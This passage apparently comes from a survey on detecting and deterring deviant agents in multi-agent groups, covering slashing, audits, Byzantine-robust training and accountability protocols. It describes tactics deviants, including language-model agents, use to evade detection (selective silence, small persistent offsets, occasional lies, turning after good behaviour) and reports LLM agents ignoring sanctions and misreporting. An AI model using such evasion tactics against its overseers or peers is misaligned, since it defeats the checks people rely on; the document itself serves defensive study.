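In the third case, slashing does provide additional protection against attackers with between one third and two thirds of the deposits. If the seven reservoir agents had equal deposits and four colluded, those four would hold 57 percent. They could cause a contradiction, but the network could slash their deposits. Budish and colleagues' protocol adds a third round of voting to the usual two so that the proof reaches honest participants in time. It normally runs at the speed of the network, but recovering from an attack could take days or weeks.

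Slashing does not undo the contradiction. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) describes a recovery procedure that removes provably guilty members and reverses only recent decisions. When message delays have a known limit, an attacker that controls less than five ninths of the group can cause at most one contradiction, and one that controls less than two thirds can cause at most two. That may be tolerable for payments the network can reverse, but reversing a decision is little help once someone has acted on it by opening a sluice.

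Deposits also work less well against participants that go silent, since an honest one may have lost its connection. Ethereum still gradually takes money from participants that appear inactive, which Budish and colleagues see as a way to enforce the assumption that honest participants stay online.

### Random recomputation in shared training

Audits can be very accurate when another machine can repeat the work exactly. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) applies such audits to volunteers who pool their computers to train a neural network. At each step, every computer calculates a *gradient*, which indicates how to adjust the model, and the group combines the results. If the group takes an ordinary average, a single false gradient can ruin it.

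Each computer first publishes a hash of its gradient. The group then randomly chooses one or more validators and the computers they will check, using a procedure that no member can predict or influence. Because the training data are public and the random seeds are known, each validator can repeat the calculation of the computer it checks. If it reports a discrepancy, all the others repeat the calculation too, and they ban the checked computer if its gradient was wrong or the validator if the accusation was false.

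A refusal to send data leaves no such proof, so a computer can demand that another be removed, but it must then leave the group too. An honest computer never does this to another honest one, so each pair that leaves includes at least one deviant. Since the deviants start out as a minority, they can't gain a majority this way.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the system on an image-recognition model with 16 computers. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps, and the model quickly recovered its accuracy. One validator per step was enough against most attacks, but an attack in which the deviants kept their false gradients within the normal range required two, or an eighth of the group's computing power. The group also masked extreme gradients to limit the damage before the bans took effect.

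This test measured detection, not deterrence, because the attackers followed a script and could not respond to the threat of a ban. With one validator, an honest computer checks any particular deviant in only about 4 percent of steps. A ban would therefore deter a single attack only if the attacker stood to lose at least 25 times as much from the ban as it gained from the attack. The method also assumes that every member has access to all the training data, so it would not suit hospitals training a model on private records.

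Later systems, including *VeriLLM* and *IMMACULATE*, apply similar random checks to language models that have finished training and are answering requests.

### Whether penalties change what language models do

A language-model agent has nothing to lose unless someone gives it a stake. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which each agent registers with a deposit and incurs penalties for failed tasks, delays and abnormal behaviour. In tests, the system contained 99.3 percent of the output from malicious agents, but it did so by isolating them, which would work just as well on agents that didn't care about their deposits.

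Hu and colleagues propose software that automatically confiscates deposits and revokes permissions. Their design can also restrict an agent because a model predicts it will misbehave. Like false accusations, this could weaken deterrence, since an agent that may be penalized anyway has less to lose by deviating.

For deterrence to work, the agent must also take the penalty into account when deciding what to do. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents in which most sanctioned agents committed another crime. The median time from a sanction to the agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on regardless. It had been instructed in its profile to create conflict, and it reasoned about a report against it as more conflict rather than as a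 disadvantage.

The experiment is weak evidence about language models in general because nearly all the sanctions fell on one agent. It does show that instructions can cancel out a penalty. Given the instructions in Anchor's profile, L was about zero and may have been negative, in which case no audit rate would have deterred Anchor.

In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everybody. People tend to contribute more when they can pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such improvement among language models of any size tested. Poor enforcement may partly explain this, since some models punished the most conspicuous contributors. However, the 32-billion-parameter model aimed its punishments at low contributors, and being able to punish still did not increase cooperation.

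*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports better cooperation in a game where players could join a group with rewards and punishments. The most cooperative models nearly always joined it, and one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed slightly more than people do. But all the models preferred rewards to punishments, while people mostly punished, and the paper questions whether the models understood deterrence. Their cooperation doesn't show that a penalty would restrain a model that had a reason to deviate.

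Training may deter deviation where announcing a penalty does not. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, to train language-model agents in simulated markets. Some agents acted out of habit, some were deterred, and some punished others. The researchers could not tell from prices alone whether punishment held a cartel together or only appeared to, so they forced an agent to deviate in a copy of the market with the same random seeds and observed how the others responded. A designer could test an audit policy similarly, by running the same agent with and without the penalty.

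It also matters whether an agent is responding to the penalty or to the rule's wording. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not tested this systematically. If Becker's account applies, compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, whatever the wording. If agents instead obey rules that seem legitimate, as some legal scholars believe people do, a designer may improve compliance more by explaining who made the rule and why than by raising L.

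### Who pays the penalty

Even if F is indifferent to its deposit, its owner probably isn't. The owner can rewrite F's instructions, install another model or shut F down, so the deterrence condition can apply to the owner's gains and losses. *Guardrails Between Agents* reaches a similar conclusion. In another of its studies, an operator was responsible for the cheating, and the paper notes that courts, contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the organisations that run agents.

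If the fault comes from the model's training, the operator may be unable to fix it. A penalty on the operator then gives it a reason to change supplier, while a penalty on the developer falls on the company that can retrain the model for everyone. But a developer can do little about an operator who tells a sound model to cheat. The group needs records of the model, its instructions and its actions to tell these cases apart, which it may not have.

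Penalties on owners also take time to work. F may keep misreporting until its owner learns of the penalty and steps in, so the group might have to suspend F in the meantime. Exclusion does little to deter an owner who can return under a new name for free. If joining required a deposit, the owner would have to pay it again each time.

### Deviants that no penalty deters

Penalties cannot deter accidental faults such as G's slipped gauge. They may encourage G's owner to inspect the gauge more often, but some faults will occur despite good maintenance. Audits still help to find these faults, but the group cannot use the deterrence formula to set the audit rate and has to consider how long it can tolerate an undetected fault.

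Some agents value their aim more than anything the group can take from them. With L at 200 and d at 0.5, even constant auditing deters only gains of up to 100. If keeping the sluice shut on a night of heavy rain is worth 1,000 to F, it will accept the loss. Budish and colleagues mention hostile states among the possible attackers of a financial network, and a state might willingly give up its deposit to disrupt one. The BAR model classes agents that value harm for its own sake as Byzantine, along with broken ones, so the protocol has to mask what they do.

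Masking can also make it possible to deter some of these agents, because it reduces g. If the group uses the median, F may gain so little from lying that a modest penalty is enough.

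## Deviation that cannot be observed or proved

The group can penalise F only if somebody establishes that F deviated. Some deviations leave no evidence, and others leave evidence that fits an innocent explanation just as well.

### Which faults leave evidence

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov worked out which faults a group can detect in principle. They suppose that the correct agents pool all their evidence, which consists of the signed messages they have sent and received. They then sort faults by what this evidence implies about a given set of suspects:

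- *Non-observable*: everything the correct agents know is consistent with the whole group having behaved correctly.
- *Ambiguous*: some agent must have deviated, but perhaps none of the suspects did.
- *Omission*: at least one suspect must have deviated, but the correct agents can infer this only if they also know that some message never went out or never arrived.
- *Commission*: the messages alone rule out the suspects' innocence.

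A group can detect omission and commission faults but not the other kinds. If a fault is non-observable, there is a possible history in which everybody behaved correctly and the correct agents saw exactly the same messages. A detection method would have to accuse somebody in one history and nobody in the other on identical evidence, which is impossible.

The computer that received 23 as the sum of two numbers from 1 to 10 can detect a fault, but the fault is ambiguous. The machine that did the adding may have made an error, or one of the senders might have supplied a 13. The computer could not have detected a wrong total of 17, because 17 is a possible sum.

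Faults confined to the deviants are non-observable. If F sends G a forbidden message and both carry on as usual with everyone else, the correct agents have the same evidence as if F had never sent it. Faults in things the other agents cannot see, such as a gauge or a screen on an agent's own premises, are also non-observable. G's slipped gauge is an example, and F could send 425 on purpose with no greater risk of detection.

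A secret message that changes nothing outside the pair may do the group no harm, but a non-observable fault can also affect everyone, as G's 425 does when it reaches all six peers. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that their limits depend on what counts as evidence. A known maximum message delay, for example, would provide more evidence.

### Why silence costs more to detect than lies

Detecting an omission is possible but expensive. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov measured the cost as the number of messages that correct agents must send, in the worst case, for each message in the original task. Here are the results for a group of 100 agents, up to 60 of which may be deviant:

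| Type of fault | Formula | Messages | If all correct agents must reach the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | f + 2 | 62 | 62 |
| Omission | 3f + 4 | 184 | 9,801, or (n − 1)² |

At least one correct agent must see both conflicting messages to catch a contradiction. Copying every message to the same f + 1 checkers ensures this with the fewest deliveries, since at least one checker must be correct. Each message is then delivered f + 2 times, including the original delivery.

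To detect omissions, a checker also has to determine whether a message reached its recipient. It cannot rely on the sender, which may have shown the message only to the checkers. The checker therefore forwards the message itself, and the recipient reports back what it received. Each of the f + 1 checkers now accounts for three messages instead of one, for a total of 3(f + 1) + 1, or 3f + 4.

Getting all the correct agents to agree that a commission fault occurred takes no more messages than detecting it, because the proof contains at most two messages and the group has to circulate it only once for each deviant. An omission cannot be proved in the same way, because the missing message may still arrive. In the worst case, this happens with every message, and all the correct agents have to drop their suspicion together each time. If deviants may be in the majority, the agents can do this only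 by broadcasting everything to everyone, so the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size.

A group with a correct majority can use fewer messages by leaving the decision to 2f + 1 checkers and accepting what most of them decide. With f = 2 and 100 agents, this takes roughly 500 messages instead of 9,801, which is still far more than the four needed to catch a lie.

### Silence towards a few peers

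*Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that withholds messages from some peers but behaves correctly towards the rest, and so avoids the suspicion that complete silence would attract from everyone. It proves that if this agent is the only deviant and is silent towards at most f honest peers, the others cannot tell it from an honest agent whom those peers are falsely accusing.

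Suppose G's owner has repaired its gauge, so F is the only deviant among the seven agents, but the group still has to allow for two. F sends nothing to A and B, and they complain. To see why C cannot tell who is at fault, compare two histories:

1. In the history where F is guilty, it sends nothing to A and B and ignores whatever they send. Otherwise it follows the protocol.
2. In the history where F is innocent, A and B are the deviants. They send nothing to F, discard its messages and complain that it is silent. Otherwise they follow the protocol.
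3. At the start, C, D, E and G have received nothing, so the two histories look the same to them.
4. Suppose the histories have looked the same to them so far. In both, F is running the correct program on messages from C, D, E and G alone, while A and B are running it on messages from everyone except F. Their next messages to C, D, E and G are therefore identical in both histories, and so are the messages that those four send one another.
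5. Repeating step 4 extends this to the whole run. The histories differ only in what passes between F and its two accusers, which nobody else can see.

If C accuses F, it wrongs an honest agent in the second history, and if it accuses A and B, it wrongs two in the first. Faster networks, random choices and extra messages do not help, since the argument still holds with them. A trusted monitor on the links would help, because it could detect whether F sent its messages.

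If F also stops sending to C, there are three complaints. At most two agents are deviant, so at least one complaint is honest and F must be guilty, provided that messages arrive on time. No protocol can therefore guarantee the identification of an agent that is silent towards fewer than f + 1 peers. The limit is lower when several deviants use the tactic at once, because assuming that one silent agent is innocent means counting the others as deviants, which leaves fewer deviants who could be false accusers. With f = 8 and three silent agents, the other two silent agents leave six possible false accusers, so the argument applies to each silent agent only if it is silent towards at most six peers.

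Cheng and colleagues' protocol, Vigil, comes close to this limit. After each vote, every agent publishes a signed list of the peers whose votes it received. Two agents count as linked only if each lists the other, and an agent may have to produce the signed votes it claims to hold. The designer also sets an *accountability resilience*, the maximum number of deviants for which the protocol guarantees that honest agents won't be accused. This number must be at least f and less than half the group.

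In an example with 31 agents, f is 8 and the accountability resilience is 10. With at most ten deviants, at least 21 agents are honest, so each honest agent has links to at least 20 others. Vigil therefore has agents accuse any peer with fewer than 20 links. An agent that is silent towards ten honest peers can still have links to the other 20, so it goes unpunished. If it is silent towards an eleventh, it has at most 19 links, and every honest agent accuses it.

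The impossibility proof rules out punishing a lone deviant only if it is silent towards eight or fewer peers. Silence towards nine or ten goes unpunished because of the resilience the designer chose. Lowering the resilience to 8 would catch it, but the guarantee against false accusations would then cover only up to eight deviants instead of ten.

A test on a real network between Beijing and Shanghai confirmed that the change is this abrupt. With 31 agents, 12 of them deviant, and the resilience set to 15, Vigil convicted none of the deviants when each was silent towards 15 peers and all 12 when each was silent towards 16.

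The group can still reach decisions under narrow silence, because agents forward votes to peers that are missing them, but the deviants can waste the group's resources indefinitely. With the resilience at 10 and eight deviants each ignoring the same ten peers, the others had to forward 1,040 votes in every *view* (one attempt at a decision). In a test with 501 agents, forwarding made up three quarters of the traffic and raised the longest wait for a decision from about 1 second to 6.3 seconds. Even without an attack, Vigil sent about three times as much data as the plain protocol it builds on.

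### When a late message can count as evidence

All of this assumes that messages arrive within a known time. Under partial synchrony, silence is only grounds for suspicion, but real networks are seldom unreliable all the time. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) examines how reliable a network must be before a group can prove who stalled it.

Without contradictory signatures, deviants in protocols like PBFT can be identified only if the network is unreliable less than half the time over any sufficiently long interval and fewer than half the agents are deviant. If the network is unreliable half the time or more, an attacker can make honest agents look guilty as often as deviants do. If half the agents are deviant, they can produce any evidence against the honest half that the honest half could produce against them. Contradictory signatures are much stronger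 evidence, and can identify deviants on a network with no known limit on delays, even if all but two agents are deviant.

The simplest version of the method divides time into periods, each long enough to give at least one honest agent a turn as leader. If the group makes no progress in a period, each agent blames the peers whose expected votes did not arrive. When the network is working, honest agents never blame one another, so a majority cannot blame an honest agent. If the network works in most periods, any agent that a majority blames in most periods must be deviant.

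Deviants can evade this rule by taking turns. Suppose 49 of 100 agents are deviant and a decision needs 67 votes. To stall the group while the network is working, 34 deviants must withhold their votes. If they rotate, each is silent in about 69 percent of the working periods. If the network works only 51 percent of the time, that is 35 percent of all periods, so the rule convicts nobody.

The full method relies on any two sets of 34 drawn from the same 49 deviants sharing at least 19 members. It discards a period if a majority blamed fewer than 34 agents, or if the list of blamed agents shares fewer than 17 members with at least half of the periods' lists. Every working period passes this test. An unreliable period can pass only if its list overlaps with a working period's list, so it must include at least 17 deviants. On average, a majority then blames at least 25.5 of the 49 deviants per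 remaining period, or 52 percent. At least one deviant must therefore have been blamed in more than half of those periods, and the group can convict it.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider their timing assumption plausible for the internet if the group judges the network over tens of hours. That may be soon enough to confiscate a deposit, but it is too slow for a decision about a sluice tonight. The method also cannot guarantee that every deviant is identified, because just over a third of the agents can stall the group while any others in the coalition follow the protocol.

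When agents are selectively silent, forwarding their missing votes keeps the group going, so there may be no stall to investigate and the silent agents keep their good standing. Vigil accuses them without waiting for a stall.

### The price of guessing

A group could settle for weaker evidence and accept some mistakes. Cheng and colleagues simulated 61 agents, 20 of them deviant, on a network that randomly lost some messages. They compared a rule that required f + 1 accusers, or 21, with one that required a majority, or 31. These are the shares of honest agents that each rule falsely accused in an average view:

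| Messages lost | 21 accusers | 31 accusers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91.2% | 0.002% |
| 5% | not reported | 46.5% |
| 10% | not reported | 100% |

The 21-accuser rule is so fragile because twenty deviants can all accuse C, and a single honest agent that misses one of C's messages then brings the count to 21. Under the majority rule, eleven honest agents have to miss a message from C in the same view. At 2 percent loss this happened only twice in 82,000 opportunities, but at 5 percent it was common. Vigil therefore combines accusations from many views before convicting an agent.

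Combining views involves a similar trade-off. On a network that included Tokyo, a tenth of the views were unreliable. When one view's accusations were enough to convict, the group convicted all 15 deviants but also ten honest agents. When it required accusations in at least 16 percent of views, it convicted no honest agents, but as that requirement rose towards half, it gradually stopped convicting deviants too.

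Excluding agents on false accusations could destroy the group. If the 61 agents excluded everyone accused by 21 peers in one view at 2 percent loss, they would remove about 37 of the 41 honest agents. If no deviants were excluded, they would outnumber the four remaining honest agents five to one. Even one mistaken exclusion would leave too few agents for masking, as in the reservoir group.

Deviants can also use a penalty for silence to harm honest agents. Vigil builds on Tendermint, a protocol that runs many proof-of-stake networks. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) explains that the agent that proposes a block of transactions in Tendermint also chooses which votes for the previous block to record. The proposer must include votes representing more than two thirds of the voting power but can leave out the rest. An honest agent whose vote it omits may lose a reward,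 and the omission may count towards a penalty for being offline.

Networks limit this danger by punishing missing votes much less than conflicting ones. Under the example settings in Secret Network's documentation, an agent that signs conflicting votes loses 5 percent of its deposit. An agent whose votes are missing from more than half of the last 22,500 blocks loses 0.01 percent and is suspended for at least ten minutes. Deviants with less than a third of the voting power get less than a third of the turns to propose blocks, so they could not get an honest agent suspended simply by leaving out its votes.

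Ethereum also treats provable misbehaviour differently from silence. According to its guide for participants, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, it forcibly removes participants that sign contradictory messages, while those that miss a vote lose at most about what the vote would have earned. If silent participants prevent the network from finalising its decisions, it gradually reduces their deposits until they hold less than a third of the total and the rest can proceed. This inactivity penalty requires no proof of misbehaviour, so honest participants can lose money too. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden regard the penalty as a heuristic with unclear guarantees.

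Even solid proof of a deviation doesn't show that it was deliberate. According to documentation from Cosmos, whose software many such networks use, an operator who misconfigures a signing device may accidentally sign a series of conflicting votes. The network then excludes the operator permanently but penalises only the first conflict, to limit the cost of an honest mistake.

When the evidence is weak, a group can respond in ways that do little harm if its suspicion is wrong. It can watch F more closely, limit how much extra traffic it will forward on F's behalf, or ask F's owner to check the connection. Cheng and colleagues suggest such measures for silence that is too narrow to punish, and point out that stronger penalties would be subject to their impossibility result.

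### When the right answer is disputed

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov stress that a fault can be defined only against a description of what a correct agent would do. For a sum, that description is exact. But suppose the seven agents are language models that have to advise whether to evacuate a village below the dam. Competent advisers with the same information may disagree, so the description has to allow both answers. F might recommend staying put because it wants the sluice kept shut, but an honest agent might have given the same advice. F's fault is therefore non-observable, even though everybody can read its advice in full.

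Research on finding the responsible agent in a group of language models mostly avoids this problem by starting from a known failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake that caused a group's incorrect final answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* likewise assumes a function that labels each completed task a success or a failure. Nobody can supply that label for the evacuation advice until the night is over, at the earliest, and even then a dry village would not prove that staying was the right decision.

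Even when a failure is certain, it can be unclear which agent to blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Several steps by different agents may meet that test, and the benchmark's convention is to blame the earliest. This is reasonable for deciding where to start repairs but a poor basis for excluding an agent, since a later agent could also have prevented the failure. *DCFA* (2026) adds that existing attribution methods often give shallow explanations and do worse on long records.

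Some of these tools include precautions against false accusation. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs its model to name an agent only on clear or reasonably strong evidence. The model must not blame an agent just because it is mentioned near the error, or for following a faulty agent's instructions unless its own action contributed. It may also report a failure without naming anyone. These rules are sensible, but they rely on the model's judgement of what counts as strong evidence.

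An audit has the same difficulty, and the deterrence formula gives an estimate of the damage. Suppose an auditor rejects 40 percent of F's dishonest advice but also 30 percent of honest advice, because it has its own views about evacuations. As before, F gains 10 from each deviation and a conviction costs 200. The group then has to audit half of all advice to deter F, since 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) × 200 = 10. An honest agent would lose an average of 30 each time it gave advice, three times what F gains by deviating. With a larger penalty, the group could audit less often, but honest agents would still lose the same amount on average. If the auditor rejected honest and dishonest advice equally often, no penalty would deter F.

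The group can make some of this conduct checkable by requiring each adviser to give, along with its verdict, a quotation from the forecast it relies on. A false quotation is then a provable fault. But F can quote accurately and still give too little weight to the rain.

### What masking can do without evidence

Masking requires no evidence, so the median still limits the harm from G's 425. It also works under selective silence. If F sends nothing to A, A can take the median of the other six figures and get 413, which is within the honest range.

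For disputed questions, masking works only if enough independent honest judgements remain. Suppose each honest agent has an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote of seven honest agents is right 97 percent of the time. If two of the seven always vote for the wrong answer, four of the five honest agents have to be right, which happens only 74 percent of the time. Following a single honest agent would be more accurate, at 80 percent, but the group does not know which agents are honest. Adding twelve more honest agents would raise the vote's accuracy to 99 percent without identifying the deviants. However, this would more than double the number of agents to run, and it would help much less if the new agents tended to make the same mistakes as the old ones.

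But the group gets no warning, just as three voting components hide the loss of one. A's median would have been the same if F had honestly reported 412 instead of 300, so A cannot tell from its result that the group already has two deviants, the most it can tolerate.

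## Deviants that adapt over time

A group that compares an agent's reports over many rounds can detect many deviations that are undetectable in a single round. A deviant that knows this can keep its lies small, tell them rarely, or behave well until a single lie would gain it a great deal.

### An offset that looks normal

In the water temperature example, the true value was 10.0 degrees and the honest reports ranged from 9.6 to 10.4, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Suppose F is now the only deviant and always reports 0.4 degrees too much. If honest errors follow a bell curve, at least one of the six honest agents will report a value that high in about two hours out of five, so F's report does not stand out.

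If honest errors are also independent from hour to hour, they tend to cancel out over time. Averaging an agent's reports over T hours divides their spread by √T, so over 16 hours it falls from 0.28 to 0.07. F's average is still 0.4 too high, nearly six times the new spread. The group can closely estimate the true temperature by taking the median of all seven averages.

F could respond by telling smaller lies. Suppose the group acts once an agent's average is off by three times the expected spread. An offset of b then takes (3 × 0.28 / b)² hours to detect:

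| F's offset (degrees) | Hours until detection | Total error in F's reports by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 71 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 1,764 | 35 |

A smaller lie does less harm per hour but more in total before the group notices it. The total matters whenever each result builds on earlier ones, such as when a group adds up hourly inflows or trains a model.

Averaging stops working if honest agents also have permanent offsets. Suppose C's thermometer hangs in a sunny inlet and always reads 0.4 too high. After 16 hours, C looks exactly like F. If the honest agents' offsets have a spread of 0.3, the spread of their averages after T hours is √(0.3² + 0.28²/T). This never falls below 0.3, so F's offset of 0.4 would not stand out however long the group averaged. Further reports make the group more certain that F differs from the others, but they do the same for C.

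The group could instead compare each agent with its own past. If C has always read high but F only started to in March, F's thermometer is worth inspecting. This comparison won't catch F if it has lied from the start or increases its offset very gradually. It may also flag C wrongly if C's owner moves the thermometer for an honest reason. Lasting differences between agents are probably common among language models, since training can push a model's answers to similar questions in the same direction every time.

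### Why rules without memory fail

The clearest theory of deviants that adapt comes from distributed training, like that of the volunteers described earlier. Each computer, or *worker*, calculates its gradient from a random sample of the data, so honest workers' gradients differ by chance. Many early defences replaced the average gradient with a median or a trimmed mean. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) got past such defences by hiding small, coordinated changes within this honest variation.

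Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain that these changes are small in any one round but add up over many. They tried the attack on an image-recognition model trained by 25 workers, five of them deviant. The model lost significant accuracy under every memoryless rule they tested.

They also proved that no cleverer memoryless rule could solve the problem. An example shows why. Suppose 100 agents, of which up to 20 may be deviant, have to estimate an average, and compare two situations:

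- *Chance*: Everyone is honest. Each figure is 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise 0, so the right answer is 1.
- *Attack*: Every honest figure is 0, so the right answer is 0. In each round, the deviants send as many 10s as chance might have produced, usually about ten.

Either way, the group receives roughly ninety 0s and ten 10s in every round. A rule that ignores who sent them can't distinguish the two situations, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, and extra rounds don't help. A record of the senders does distinguish them. After 50 rounds, nearly every agent has sent a 10 at least once if the 10s are due to chance, while under the attack 80 agents never have.

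Karimireddy and colleagues' result means that training with a memoryless rule can leave an error of at least the order of δσ²/μ, however long the training lasts. Here δ is the share of deviants and σ² is the variance of honest gradients. μ measures how sharply the error rises around the best solution, so a slower rise allows a larger remaining error.

The theorem applies to large groups because it requires enough deviants to imitate chance, at least 23 for 100 rounds. The experiment with five deviants suggests that the problem also arises in smaller groups, though seven agents may be too few for the theorem to apply.

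Memory helps only if the deviants stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers could be deviant in each round, the same limit would apply to every method, including those that keep records. They suggest registering all participants in advance so that a deviant can't pretend to be someone else.

### Memory without accusations

Their remedy is *momentum*, a standard technique in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of its latest one:

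mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁.

Here gₜ is the worker's new gradient, mₜ₋₁ is its previous average, and β sets how much weight the previous average gets. With β at 0.9, the average mostly reflects the last ten or so rounds.

In the temperature example, this would reduce the spread of honest figures from 0.28 to about 0.06. F can still send any number, but 10.4 is now an obvious extreme that ordinary trimming can remove. To pass as normal, F has to reduce its offset to roughly 0.1. The group achieves this without accusing anyone. Each agent remembers only its own past reports, and the group combines the current messages much as before.

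Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with *centered clipping*, a masking rule that limits how far each report can count as being from the previous round's result. Suppose the previous result was 10.0, the limit is 0.5, and the deviants send two reports of 100. Each counts as 10.5, so the average of all seven reports is 10.14, slightly better than trimming's 10.2. In the experiments, clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers, even under Baruch and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally improved the other masking rules too.

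With momentum, the error can keep shrinking as training continues. It depends on (1/n + δ)/T, where n is the number of workers, δ is the fraction who are deviant, and T is the number of rounds. With five deviants among 25 workers, training takes about six times as many rounds to reach the same error as it would if all 25 were honest. The proof for centered clipping covers groups in which at most a tenth of the workers are deviant, although the rule also did well in experiments with a larger fraction.

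A running average also reacts slowly to real changes. If the water level rose suddenly, an average with β at 0.9 would register only about half of the rise after seven hours. Training can allow for this by changing the model in small steps, but an operator controlling a sluice during a storm needs current readings.

### Memory with exclusion

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use memory to remove deviants. A central server, which the method assumes is honest, follows this procedure:

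1. It adds up each worker's gradients over a short window of rounds and a long one.
2. For each window, it chooses as a reference a worker whose total is close to the totals of more than half the workers.
3. It permanently excludes any worker whose total is too far from the reference in either window.
4. It updates the model with the average gradient of the remaining workers.

The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window's length, as chance differences do. Over 100 hours in the temperature example, an honest agent's total error is typically about 2.8 degrees, while F's reaches 40. If the group allows three times that typical error, or 8.4 degrees, F can stay only by keeping its average offset below 0.084 degrees. Over 10,000 hours, that limit falls to 0.0084 degrees, so F can remain in the group forever only by doing less and less harm per hour.

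Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for training. If fewer than half the workers are deviant, the server is very unlikely to exclude an honest one, and any deviants it fails to exclude don't slow training much.

Karimireddy and colleagues object that the proof assumes honest gradients never stray more than a fixed distance from the true one, which even normally distributed noise would violate. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say their results also hold, with slightly slower training, for noise whose extremes are about as rare as a normal distribution's. This doesn't cover noise with more frequent extremes, which Karimireddy and colleagues consider common in modern training. They also regard permanent removal as very risky. A version that clears the list of suspects at the end of each window avoids this risk, but it depends on choosing the right window length.

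These results show that a group may need memory to resist small, persistent lies, but not necessarily exclusion. Exclusion has a better guarantee on speed. With 25 workers, five of them deviant, training takes about twice as many rounds as it would with no deviants, compared with six times as many without exclusion. However, at least some of this advantage comes from the stricter assumption about noise. Exclusion may still be worthwhile for practical reasons, such as to stop paying a deviant for useless work.

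Both methods require every worker to take part in every round, which is unrealistic for volunteers or phones. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that a group can tolerate Byzantine workers even when only some workers take part in each round. Its method limits the size of the differences between gradients instead of the size of the gradients themselves.

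A harder problem is that honest workers may have different data. A hospital that trains on its own patients will send gradients that differ from other hospitals' in every round. Momentum won't average out this difference, and an exclusion rule may treat the hospital as a deviant. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that methods that assume similar data may fail in such cases.

### Deviants that lie only some of the time

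A deviant can tell large lies occasionally instead of small ones constantly. This tactic is a problem for groups of robots that judge one another's messages by physical clues, such as whether a radio signal came from the direction the sender claims. Each message gets a *trust value* between 0 and 1, and each robot tracks these values for its neighbours.

Earlier methods excluded a neighbour if its average trust value fell below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, explain why this fails. Suppose honest messages average 0.7 and false ones 0.3. A neighbour that lies in one in five messages averages 0.62, so it stays in the group indefinitely. An honest robot whose sensor sometimes fails would produce the same pattern.

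Their method adds up each neighbour's trust values and compares each total with the highest. A neighbour stays only while the gap between its total and the highest is below a threshold that rises over time. Chance differences between honest neighbours grow with the square root of the number of rounds, while the gap for a neighbour that lies regularly grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds. A threshold that rises at a rate between the two will eventually separate regular liars from honest neighbours.

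Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, extended the method to deviants that decide when to lie based on their own past conduct. Their simulation used a threshold of about √(t ln t) after t rounds. With the averages above, a liar's expected gap passes it at these points:

| Share of messages that are false | Rounds needed | False messages by then |
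|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 20% | 1,100 | 220 |

As with small offsets, more restrained deviants do more damage before the group catches them. Aydın and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation with 10 honest agents and 15 deviants. The honest agents always reached agreement, but deviants that revealed themselves in only 20 percent of rounds caused a larger error in the result than those that did so in 80 percent. When the deviants were easy to detect, most of the remaining error came from honest agents wrongly excluding one another.

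A deviant can also lie less and less often. Akgün and colleagues prove that the honest agents will eventually identify it as long as its probability of lying falls more slowly than 1/√t. The guarantee doesn't cover a deviant whose probability of lying falls faster, although the group might still catch it. With the averages above, such a deviant could tell about 1,500 lies in the first 10,000 rounds (15 percent of its messages) or 19,000 in the first million (2 percent).

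The proof assumes that all honest neighbours have the same average trust value. If C's radio is badly placed and its messages average 0.65 instead of 0.7, C's gap grows by 0.05 per round and passes the threshold after about 3,250 rounds. So a rule sensitive enough to catch every occasional liar will eventually also exclude an honest agent with a slight but permanent disadvantage.

This method also gives a weaker guarantee than trimming. Deviants can influence the result until the others exclude them, so the agreed value can fall outside the range of the honest agents' starting values. If the decision can wait, the agents can reduce this risk by observing one another for a while before using the values they receive.

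### Language-model agents that turn

In September 2026, Kumal and colleagues tested how quickly DART, their system of reputation scores and deposits, isolated agents that turned against the group. The simulation had 19 honest agents and three deviants, which behaved well until round 30, then began corrupting their work. DART gave each task an anomaly score from 0 to 1, based mainly on whether the task failed, the quality of the work and the result of an independent check. It permanently quarantined any agent whose average score over its last five tasks reached 0.65.

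DART took 2 rounds to isolate the agent that corrupted all its tasks, 11 to isolate the one that corrupted 70 percent, and 20 to isolate the one that corrupted 60 percent. It didn't quarantine any honest agents. The group's success rate fell from 100 to 87.6 percent during the attack and recovered to 99.8 percent afterwards.

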